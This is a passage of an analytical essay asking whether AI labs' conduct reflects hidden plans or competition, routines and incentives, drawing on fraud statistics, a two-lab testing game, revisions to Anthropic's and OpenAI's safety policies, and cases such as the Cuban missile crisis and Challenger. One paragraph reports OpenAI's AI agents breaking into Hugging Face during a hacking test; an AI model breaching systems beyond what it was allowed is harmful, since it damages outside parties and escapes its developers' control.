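If both are true, the share of fraud that people normally detect is the rate of discovered fraud at ordinary companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. The best estimate of that share was 0.33. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing frauds that later came to light, which implies that about 10% (3.4% divided by 0.33) were committing fraud, whether or not it was ever discovered.

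The first assumption held up fairly well. On eight measures of fraud or fraud risk, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies before the scandal, and the groups again did not differ significantly in 2004–2006. The second is probably false, since even suspicious auditors miss things. If they did miss some fraud, then less than a third of fraud is detected and the true rate of fraud is higher than 10%.

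The figures depend on the method and the definition of fraud. In a 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales put the rate at one company in seven, with a quarter of frauds detected. In the final paper, serious misreporting of the kind auditors catch affects about 2.5% of large companies a year, while accounting violations beyond clerical errors affect 41%.

Fraud is also only a rough proxy for a hidden strategy. The companies settled these cases out of court, so nobody proved intent. A finance chief who inflates revenue in one bad quarter may only be trying to survive until the next. Leaders can also conceal a long-term goal without breaking securities law, and a count of frauds would miss those cases. Some fraud cases come much closer to a hidden plan. For example, the auction house Sotheby's fixed prices with its rival Christie's and didn't tell shareholders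 that its revenue depended on the price-fixing. The data are also about two decades old and come from companies with public shareholders, which several AI labs have never had.

So the 10% figure can't be used as the probability that a particular lab has a hidden plan. It is more useful for judging the claim that somebody would have talked about such a plan. If about two-thirds of frauds normally go undetected, despite auditors, regulators and lawyers who profit from finding them, silence is weak evidence against a plan that only a few executives would need to know about.

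## How does competition produce behaviour that nobody planned?

Insiders' silence is only weak evidence against a small hidden plan, so mundane explanations need evidence of their own. Anthropic cited one such explanation, competition, when it dropped its pause commitment. Competition is a good explanation only if it can lead labs to do things that none of their leaders wanted.

### A race between two labs

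Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple example. Suppose two labs are about to release new models. Each must decide whether to test its model for a long time or only briefly, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each lab, counting money, reputation and safety together, with Lab A's number first.

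| | Lab B tests for long | Lab B tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests for long | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A tests briefly | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B runs long tests, Lab A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by running short tests, because it reaches customers first. If Lab B runs short tests, Lab A gets 1 by running long tests and 2 by running short ones. Short tests are better by 1 in either case, so Lab A's managers don't need to guess what Lab B will do. Lab B's managers are in the same position. Both labs therefore run short tests and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both ran long tests.

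Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs cut their testing because they had no agreement to maintain it, although an outsider who saw the cuts happen in the same month might suspect collusion. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that similarly describes a race to the bottom on safety. Felstead adds that fear of US antitrust law may discourage labs from making agreements that would help, such as a joint promise to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

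Real labs release models again and again, which gives them another way to sustain long testing. Suppose each lab tests for a long time until the other cuts its testing, and tests only briefly from then on. A lab that cuts first gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If its managers value each round at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to d ÷ (1 − d), which is at least 1 when d is at least one half. Labs that care at least half as much about the next round as about this one can therefore keep testing for a long time. But this works only if each lab can see what the other is doing and neither believes that the next model will decide the race for good.

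The result also depends on how large the reward for haste is. Suppose customers become wary of rushed models, so that a lab that tests briefly while its rival tests for a long time gets 2.5 instead of 4. Lab A now does best by copying Lab B. If Lab B tests for a long time, Lab A gets 3 by doing the same and 2.5 by testing briefly. If Lab B tests briefly, Lab A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by testing for a long time. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both labs test for a long time and one in which both test briefly, because in each case neither lab can do better by changing course alone.

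The outcome depends on what the labs' leaders believe about each other. If Lab A's managers think Lab B will test for long with probability p, they can expect 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from testing for long. They can expect 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p, from testing briefly. Testing for long is the better choice only if p is more than two-thirds. A chief executive can therefore change the result by persuading a rival that their own lab will test for long, or by repeatedly telling staff that the rival is reckless.

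Anyone who says that competition forced a lab to cut its testing is claiming that the reward for haste is closer to 4 than to 2.5. That comparison may hold for some risks and not others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces help discourage accidents that harm a product's own buyers, but do too little about catastrophes that harm other people. A lab could therefore have good commercial reasons to test whether its chatbot gives customers wrong answers, but much weaker ones to test whether the chatbot could help a stranger make a weapon.

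### Survivors that seem to have planned

The managers in this game compare their options, but the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can produce sensible-looking behaviour even when managers don't. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so after a while everyone still driving is on it. An observer might praise their foresight, although they were only lucky. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and other firms copy them.

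Suppose ten AI companies start with different release policies, and investors keep funding only the three that grow fastest. Those three all release early and often. Perhaps one founder had worked out that speed would win, and the other two were just impatient. All three would look strategic, and we couldn't tell from their shared behaviour which one had planned it. Trout lists overconfidence among the problems of the frontier AI industry, along with "an existential race to capture market share".

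Stories of this kind are easy to make up, because almost any practice that lasts benefits somebody. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster set a stricter standard for explaining a practice by its benefit to a group. The benefit must be real, the people who produce it must not intend it, and the people who receive it must not recognise where it comes from. Above all, the benefit must keep the practice going through some feedback, which the explanation has to identify.

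For AI labs, the most likely feedback is money. Quick releases attract users, users attract investment, and investment pays for the computing power to train the next model. Showing that the market selects for haste would require evidence that labs that tested for longer went on to lose customers or raise less money. This would be hard to collect because only a handful of frontier labs exist, and most have been competing for only a few years.

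The labs also fail Elster's condition that nobody recognises the effect. Amodei calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real". Executives who understand the feedback and go along with it are making a choice, so they are more like the managers in the two-lab game than Alchian's travellers.

### Microsoft's fear of Google

In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent a private four-page email headed "thoughts on OpenAI" to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the co-founder. Confino (2024) describes the exchange as the start of Microsoft's investment in AI. According to Quartz, Scott had at first been "highly dismissive", but became "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. *Fear of Google Pushed Microsoft to OpenAI Partnership* quotes Scott as saying that Microsoft had very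 smart people in its search, vision and speech teams, but that the core deep learning groups within those teams were very small and had limited ambitions. The following month Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

Scott wrote the email to two colleagues more than a year before the US government brought the antitrust case against Google in which it became public. The email is therefore good evidence that fear of a rival influenced the investment. But the released version is heavily redacted, so Scott may have given other reasons too.

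Scott saw the gap described in the email, and Microsoft deliberately set out to close it, much as Canon did with Xerox. Competition gave Microsoft's leaders a reason to act, but it takes their intent to explain what they did. Nobody needed to plan the effect on other companies. Microsoft was protecting itself against Google, but its money also made OpenAI a stronger competitor, which gave other companies a reason to hurry.

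### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI has written this kind of reaction into its safety rules. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how the company will handle models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

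1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause attracted criticism. In terms of the game, it replaces "test for long" with "test for long unless a rival clearly doesn't". OpenAI promises to stay above the rival's level, which limits the concession. But that level could be very low, and the least careful lab would then decide how far everybody else may go. A rival's release can matter even without the clause, because the OpenAI staff who advise on whether safeguards are sufficient consider what other companies have already released.

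The Decoder notes that the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Haste is the obvious explanation, but the reviews could also be shorter because more of the testing is automated. OpenAI says in the framework that it can now improve its models more often and with less training, so it needs automated tests that can keep up, along with occasional slower investigations by experts. Automated tests can take less time without being less thorough. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know which tests OpenAI had stopped doing, as well as how many days it spent on reviews.

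Anthropic has revised its policy more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists changes since the first version, with reasons for most of them. These are some of the changes that reduced what the company had promised.

| Version | What Anthropic reduced | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | The shorter interval left too little time for thorough testing |
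| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Unnecessary complexity |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Its security standard for the next level of models no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause alone | A collective action problem among developers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees see unredacted Risk Reports, instead of all regular staff | Some information is too sensitive to share widely |

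Other changes went in the opposite direction. For example, version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

Anthropic attributed only one of the five reductions in the table, the one in version 3.0, to competition. Blaming competition for every weakening of the policy therefore goes beyond what the company has admitted. But its stated reasons for the other four may be incomplete. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. A release date can put pressure on a safety team even if a list of changes doesn't mention it.

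Anthropic justified version 3.0 by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Yet Anthropic adds in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise before it had faced a choice between pausing alone and falling behind. It was responding to what it expected its rivals to do, so its leaders' beliefs are an important part of the explanation.

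In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, but only under conditions that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level are well protected, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. This second promise resembles the best strategy in the game with two stable outcomes, where a lab tests for a long time if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case that critics worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

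Zvi Mowshowitz says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it has broken its commitments. Some of them now regard every lab's safety promises as worthless, and many expect Anthropic to make no effort that would interfere much with its business plans. Mowshowitz also asks why any other lab should make a commitment if Anthropic can't. This is a serious worry in the second version of the game, where long testing is worthwhile for a lab only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will do the same. A broken promise lowers that confidence. Even if Anthropic was right about its rivals, it may have made them less likely to hold back.

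Williams and Freund write that their first reaction to the update was also rather negative, but they point to Anthropic's new promise to adopt competitors' better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the update has so far affected its promises more than its protections.

### Expert opinion and a case study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. The experts rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval: 12.0% to 21.6%) that these dynamics would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and about a 7% chance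 with practical, cost-effective precautions.

These numbers are opinions, as Saeri and colleagues make clear. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a much lower bar. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics were not among the five most common choices. The survey described this risk to them as a race that makes unsafe releases more likely. Their answers therefore show how dangerous they think such a race would be, not how far competition explains any particular decision by a lab.

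In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has people or committees who review the ethics of its products but have little influence on what it does. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and finds that ethical oversight was more visible than powerful in all four. Frimpong attributes this mainly to pressure to release products quickly, and finds no sign that the companies had openly rejected ethics.

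The evidence doesn't establish that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies or internal disputes, so there is no calmer market or less troubled company to compare them with. One of the main examples, Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, happened about two years before ChatGPT greatly intensified the race. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still counted the company as support for the theory, and it is hard to see what evidence would have counted against it.

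A single researcher did all the coding, from public sources and without interviews or internal records. Frimpong acknowledges that the findings can't show definitively what the companies intended. The study is more useful for the questions it suggests, such as whether a safety team has the authority to delay a release and whether it gets less time when a rival is about to launch.

### "We had no choice"

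Even in the first version of the game, a lab can test for a long time when its rival doesn't. Its payoff is 1 instead of 2, so restraint leaves it worse off but is still possible. A lab that claims it had no choice must therefore mean something stronger, either that restraint would have ruined it or that restraint would have done no good. Anthropic's argument about careless developers setting the pace is mostly the second claim. It could be correct, but it is also convenient, because it puts the blame on rivals and governments. Like Bowman's statement about the political environment, it doesn't show by itself whether a lab is being honest.

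Labs' behaviour is more informative when restraint puts them at a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not promise to pause alone, but in November it still delayed training its next models. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and Constantin reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. The two are consistent, because Anthropic could choose a delay it could withstand without promising to pause even when that would be ruinous. But its ability to delay for six weeks shows that it had some freedom to act despite competition.

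OpenAI also accepted new burdens in 2026. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might cross its most serious threshold for cyberattacks. In August it announced stronger monitoring and security, which would guide how fast it developed new models, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI still faced competition, but the incident had given it strong reasons to be more careful.

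Labs in the same market can have different incentives, so differences in their behaviour don't refute the competitive explanation. Google DeepMind has a rich parent company, while a lab that depends on its next round of investment may not survive a long delay. Anthropic's position had also changed by November. It had just sold shares to the public, and Nolan describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once considered its closest ally. Both changes could have made a delay more attractive than in February. But someone who attributes haste to competition and restraint to some other incentive can explain any behaviour after the event, so the explanation is more useful if it predicts which labs will hurry and when.

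The labs helped to create the race, which is a harder problem for the "no choice" defence. In its charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI worried early on about a competitive race that would leave no time for adequate precautions, and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, adding another competitor. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company can also pull others towards better practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing encourages others to race, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this.

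Anthropic's defenders can answer that Google, OpenAI and others would have raced without it. This is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened. But competition can explain why a lab took a particular shortcut in 2026 without explaining why its founders deliberately entered the race with some idea of the risks.

A lab that believes competition has trapped it should want a rule that binds every lab. Suppose a regulator in the first version of the game deducted 1.5 from the payoff of any lab that tested briefly. Testing briefly would then earn 2.5 instead of 4 if the rival tested for long, and 0.5 instead of 2 if the rival also tested briefly. Each lab would do better by testing for long, whatever its rival did, and both would end up with 3 instead of 2. A lab that blames competition but lobbies against such a rule is much harder to believe. Some labs have proposed limits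 of this kind, though they may have other reasons for doing so.

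## How do routines and internal politics produce an apparent strategy?

The two-lab game treats each lab as a single player with one set of payoffs. Real companies have departments that follow their own procedures and managers who disagree about what the company should do. Organisation theorists have described several ways such a company can appear to have a plan when it doesn't. Most of their evidence comes from governments, manufacturers and universities.

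### Three explanations of a blockade

The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares foreign policy to a chess game that somebody watches on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The viewer would assume that one player was trying to win. After several games, though, the viewer might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations was moving the pieces, each by its own routine, or that several players with different aims were bargaining over every move. Allison turned these possibilities into three models, best known from the version he published in 1969:

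1. In the rational-actor model, a government chooses as one sensible person would. Analysts work backwards from what it did to the goal that would make the action reasonable.
2. In the organisational-process model, the action is the output of large organisations following standard procedures. Leaders can choose only among things their organisations already know how to do.
3. In the bureaucratic-politics model, the action results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, beliefs and interests. The result may be something none of them wanted.

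He applied all three to the same decision. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and a group of advisers, the ExCom, considered six kinds of response, from doing nothing to invading the island, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

Seen as a rational choice, the blockade was a middle course. It was firm enough to show that the United States meant to have the missiles removed, but it killed nobody, and it left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide whether his ships would turn back. Any fighting would start in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was much stronger.

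The account based on routines begins with the "surgical" air strike, on the missiles alone, that Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred. The Air Force's existing plan for attacking Cuba was for a much larger war, with at least 500 sorties against airfields, depots and artillery as well as missile sites. Its manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so its commanders assumed that some might move before the bombers arrived, and they would not guarantee success. Moving and reassembling a missile actually took six days, but nobody established this until the following week, after Kennedy had made his choice.

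The bargaining account focuses on who argued for what. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, first thought the missiles made little military difference, then settled on the blockade as the least dangerous strong response. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. Once Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and close aide, joined them, the three advisers the president trusted most all supported the blockade. The supporters of an air strike included the military chiefs, whose judgement he trusted much less.

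Each account fits the blockade. Someone who knew only that it had worked would probably have accepted the first account and credited Kennedy with foresight.

### What the leader could have changed

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objects that Allison makes the president look much weaker than he was. A president appoints department heads, decides whose advice to hear and can dismiss people who disagree with him. Robert Kennedy took part in the crisis because his brother wanted him there, not because his job entitled him to. When the Soviets shot down an American plane over Cuba, the ExCom decided to bomb a missile base in response, but the president overruled it.

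Krasner also attacks the idea that "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials argue for whatever suits their department. His counterexample is McNamara, who ran the Defense Department but was among the least warlike people in the discussions. Allison had blamed a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force for a ten-day delay in the flight that found the missiles. Krasner attributes only five of those days to the quarrel and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather.

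In his view, routines take over mainly where the leader isn't paying attention, and leaders choose what to pay attention to. The same test is useful for companies. An AI lab's routines might well explain the wording of a minor technical report that no executive read. They are a weaker explanation of Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, because the chief executive and board approved the decision.

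Krasner concedes that Allison is more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they make them. For example, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and Allison infers from the ships' positions that the Navy didn't move it. But Krasner warns that leaders may prefer the public to think of them as "ineffectual rather than evil", much as Ballantyne and Ditto warned about people who feign confusion.

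In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) argue that it is hard to tell what Allison's models assume. They classify models of policymaking by the number of decision-makers, whether they share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's accounts of routines and of bargaining can both fall into the category of many imperfectly rational people with different goals, so evidence for one may also be evidence for the other. The bargaining model also has so many variables that it is hard to work out what each one contributes.

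Bendor and Hammond also object that people who want the same thing can still argue fiercely about how to get it. They see little sign of bargaining in the ExCom, such as trading favours or splitting the difference, and think Kennedy made the decision himself. The Anthropic employees who disagreed about what their security standard required may likewise have shared a goal but held different beliefs. An argument inside a lab is only weak evidence that factions were competing for control.

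Bendor and Hammond also reject Allison's assumption that simple routines lead to simple, predictable behaviour. Chess has six kinds of piece and a short list of rules, but far too many possible games for anyone to explore. Even one line of arithmetic can produce results that look random. If x starts at 0.4 and is repeatedly replaced with 3.7 × x × (1 − x), the next five values are about 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the series never settles into a repeating pattern.

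This makes routines a better explanation of apparent cunning than Allison realised. A lab whose only rule is to copy its main rival's last move will look principled when the rival is careful and ruthless when the rival is careless. Observers may think it is timing these changes skilfully.

### Inertia, spare solutions and patterns nobody chose

Organisational inertia is a firm's tendency to keep doing what its routines, staff and structure already do. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that inertia is a by-product of success. Customers and investors favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. To do both, organisations have to reproduce the same structure from day to day, which makes them slow to change. Those that survive the kind of market selection Alchian described therefore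 tend to be rigid. Hannan and Freeman also thought that an organisation risks its survival when it changes something basic, such as its goals or core technology, because it loses the routines that made it reliable.

An organization's inertia can look like determination from outside, as in Allison's example of Soviet missiles. American analysts in the 1950s expected the Soviet Union to build a large force of intercontinental missiles, because that seemed its best strategy. It built them slowly, and instead deployed enough medium-range missiles to destroy its European targets three times over. Allison points out that the Soviet army, which had always prepared for war in Europe, controlled the missiles until 1960, so the deployment may have reflected the army's habits rather than a deliberate plan to intimidate Europe.

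Inertia is much worse at explaining sudden reversals. Krasner's example is Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972, after more than two decades of American hostility to its government. Inertia may also be weaker at most frontier AI labs than in an army. Hannan and Freeman expected it to increase with an organization's age and size, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all young. Google is a more likely place to find it.

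*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, describes a more disorderly process in organisations such as universities, where goals are vague, nobody fully understands how the work gets done, and people drift in and out of decisions. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a decision arrive more or less independently, so a solution may exist before the problem it ends up solving. People throw whatever problems and solutions they have into the nearest meeting, as if into a garbage can, and the outcome depends largely on which ones happen to be there together.

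Suppose engineers at an AI lab build a tool for checking users' ages, and nobody wants it. A year later parents sue the company, and executives present the tool as their response. A journalist who finds the old design documents might wrongly conclude that the lab had been waiting for an excuse to collect users' IDs.

Someone in the organisation may still have wanted the solution all along. The US military chiefs had long had plans for invading Cuba, and the missiles gave them an occasion to argue for it. But the model gives reason to doubt that the organisation as a whole shared that aim. In 2001, Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts criticised the computer simulation that Cohen and colleagues used to develop their theory, arguing that its decision-makers moved from one choice to the next in packs, which is far more orderly than the theory describes.

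An emergent strategy is a consistent pattern in a firm's actions that nobody decided on beforehand. Henry Mintzberg and James Waters developed the idea in *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985). They argued that a strategy is perfectly deliberate only if the organisation had precise intentions, practically everyone in it shared them, and events turned out exactly as intended. A perfectly emergent strategy would be a pattern with no intention behind it. They thought both extremes were rare. Leaders often set a general direction and let their staff work out the rest, which is close to what Canon's managers did.

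Mintzberg's favourite example was the National Film Board of Canada, which made mostly short documentaries. One film ran longer than expected, so the board had to show it in cinemas. Other film-makers noticed and made long films too, and the board soon had a feature-film strategy that nobody had proposed.

A firm can also look far-sighted because it tried several approaches at once. Bendor and Hammond describe how the US Navy had several teams work independently on a key part of its Polaris missile, so that one team's failure wouldn't delay the whole project. If each of five independent teams has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Outsiders who hear only about the successful team may think its managers knew which approach would work.

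### Honda in America

The best-known dispute about emergent strategy concerns Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market. Honda opened its American business in 1959, and by 1964 it was selling nearly half of all motorcycles in the United States. In 1975 the Boston Consulting Group explained this success in a report for the British government, which wanted to know why British manufacturers had lost so much ground. The consultants described a strategy based on cost, in which Honda built up huge sales of small motorcycles in Japan, lowered its costs as it gained experience, and used those low costs to enter the American market with small, cheap machines before moving on to larger ones.

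Richard Pascale, a management scholar, interviewed six Honda executives involved in the company's American venture in Tokyo in 1982 and published their account in 1984. Kihachiro Kawashima, who had led the venture, told him that Honda had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". The Japanese finance ministry let the company take only $250,000 out of the country, less than half of it in cash. Kawashima and his colleagues shared a cheap flat in Los Angeles, where some slept on the floor, and stacked crates in their warehouse by hand.

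Honda hoped to sell large motorcycles in America. Soichiro Honda, the founder, was particularly confident about them because he thought their handlebars looked like the Buddha's eyebrows. But Americans rode further and faster than the Japanese, and in the spring of 1960 the motorcycles began to leak oil and their clutches failed. Honda's engineers in Japan had to redesign the parts.

Meanwhile the staff had been riding Honda's smallest model, the 50cc Super Cub, around Los Angeles on errands. People noticed, and a buyer from the department store chain Sears called. The managers had been reluctant to promote the Super Cub because they feared it would spoil their image with serious motorcyclists, but their large machines were breaking down and they had little choice but to sell it. Many of the shops that wanted it sold sporting goods rather than motorcycles. Even the slogan, "You meet the nicest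 people on a Honda", began as a student's coursework, and Honda's managers disagreed about whether to use it.

The consultants' side replied in a 1996 exchange in the *California Management Review*. Michael Goold, who had worked on the report, said its purpose was to advise the British industry on what to do next, not to record how Honda's managers had reached their decisions. Richard Rumelt, a strategy scholar, accepted that the managers had improvised but argued that Honda's engines and costs still mattered. He thought anyone who could design a great motorcycle engine could learn all the strategy they needed in a few days, while a strategy expert might never learn to design the engine.

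Pascale's own article supports part of this reply. Honda had sold about 168,000 Super Cubs in Japan in 1959, so it was already making them cheaply and well when Sears called. A firm without those advantages could have improvised just as cleverly and failed. The executives Pascale interviewed were also recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and a story of luck and persistence is attractive for successful executives to tell.

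The second edition of *Essence of Decision*, the book by Allison and Zelikow that grew out of Allison's article, opens with a passage from Alexis de Tocqueville that applies to both sides. Tocqueville had noticed that outsiders who write history look for general causes, while participants attribute everything to particular incidents, and he presumed that both were "equally deceived". The consultants were right that low costs helped Honda win, but wrong to infer that Honda had planned its route into the market. Honda's leaders did want it to become a second Ford, which is why Hamel and Prahalad listed it among their examples of strategic intent.

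### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets, which let hot gas escape.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the conference call, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection. Because NASA was behind schedule and under political pressure, it looked as though its managers had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives.

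The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research with much the same suspicion. But in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she reports that people had mostly followed the rules they seemed to have broken. For example, NASA had formally waived a safety requirement for the joint, but waivers were a standard procedure with their own paperwork and reviews.

Vaughan found a pattern that went back to 1981, when engineers first saw heat damage to an O-ring after a flight. They treated it as a warning, investigated, found reasons to think the joint had enough safety margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next time they saw damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Each step seemed reasonable, and by 1986 NASA was flying with damage that its original design did not allow at all. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". An AI lab could follow the same path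 if it accepted a slightly worse result on a safety test with each new model.

Her critics think she blames the managers too little. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, saw the final decision as managers using their power over engineers who had objected, and wrote that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power". Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation to launch. In his 2009 memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, he describes managers giving in to pressure and a later attempt to hide what had happened.

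Vaughan's explanation is strongest for the years before the accident, when even the engineers who later objected had agreed that the shuttle could fly. It is less convincing for the night before the launch, when the people who knew the joint best advised against launching and their managers overruled them. But even Perrow's version requires only managers who wanted to keep to a schedule and had the authority to do so, not a long-term plan.

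### Didn't want to, or didn't know how

In *Why organizations fail*, the economists Garicano and Rayo (2015) distinguish two reasons why people in an organisation may fail to act in its interests. People may not want to, which is a failure of incentives, or they may not know how to, which is a failure of information. Garicano and Rayo call the second kind "bounded rationality", because people have limited time and limited ability to work things out or explain them to each other.

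Perrow explains the Challenger disaster mainly as a failure of incentives, but there is also a case that it was a failure of information. The engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, and some of that damage had occurred in warm weather, so the danger of cold was hard to see. When the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley included the undamaged flights in a 1989 analysis, they estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F (−1°C). The data had been available before the launch, but nobody had combined them in this way.

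Incentives can also leave an organization uninformed. Garicano and Rayo give the example of the FBI before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its agents advanced their careers by solving their own cases, so they had little reason to help colleagues look for wider patterns that might have revealed the plot. An outsider who saw that the agency had the clues and did nothing might suspect that it wanted the attacks to happen. Subordinates may even hide compromising facts from a boss to protect him, which makes his ignorance look arranged when it may not be.

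How to judge a lab that misses a danger in its own model depends on whether the cause was poor communication or bad incentives. If two teams each had half of the evidence, better communication might be enough. It would do little if both teams knew that reporting the danger would delay a release and cost them their bonuses. In that case, it also matters who set the bonuses and whether they foresaw the effect. Garicano and Rayo caution that hindsight can make bad luck look like a predictable failure, and they treat their cases as parables, not as proof of causation.

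### Responsible people in an irresponsible company

The 2025 essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* applies similar reasoning to AI labs. It begins with a deliberately crude choice between accepting a 10% chance of destroying the world and certainly losing 20% of market share. A company that cared only about money would take the gamble, because the end of the world would be no worse for it financially than bankruptcy. The essay argues that the company might do this even if every employee would rather lose the market share.

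Hiring could produce an apparent strategy. Suppose the true risk is 10%, people's estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and only people with estimates below 5% are willing to work at the lab. The staff will then sincerely believe, on average, that the risk is 2.5%, though nobody has deceived them. Employees may think objecting is pointless if they expect the lab to replace anyone who objects, and if they all reason this way, nobody objects. The lab may also divide its work so that no team sees enough to recognise the danger. None of this requires deliberate plotting. The essay offers these mechanisms as possibilities and doesn't claim that they are the main ones at real labs.

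An OpenAI employee who compared the list with life at the company said selective hiring was "very real", because many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join and others leave because of the stress. The employee thought compartmentalizing information probably mattered much less, because teams in a large company fail to talk to each other anyway and getting them to do so takes constant work. The employee also thought that people rarely lose their jobs for caring about extinction, and that most of those who left had felt sidelined or unhappy.

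This is one person's impression of one lab, and other commenters disputed what it meant. One argued that if a company's signals about safety deter worried people from applying, and worried employees feel sidelined, the obvious interpretation is that the company filtered them out on purpose. Another thought the essay had missed a motive at least as important as those it listed, which is that many employees believe the world is safer if their own company stays ahead, because whoever replaced it would be worse. People at several competing labs believe this, though they can't all be right.

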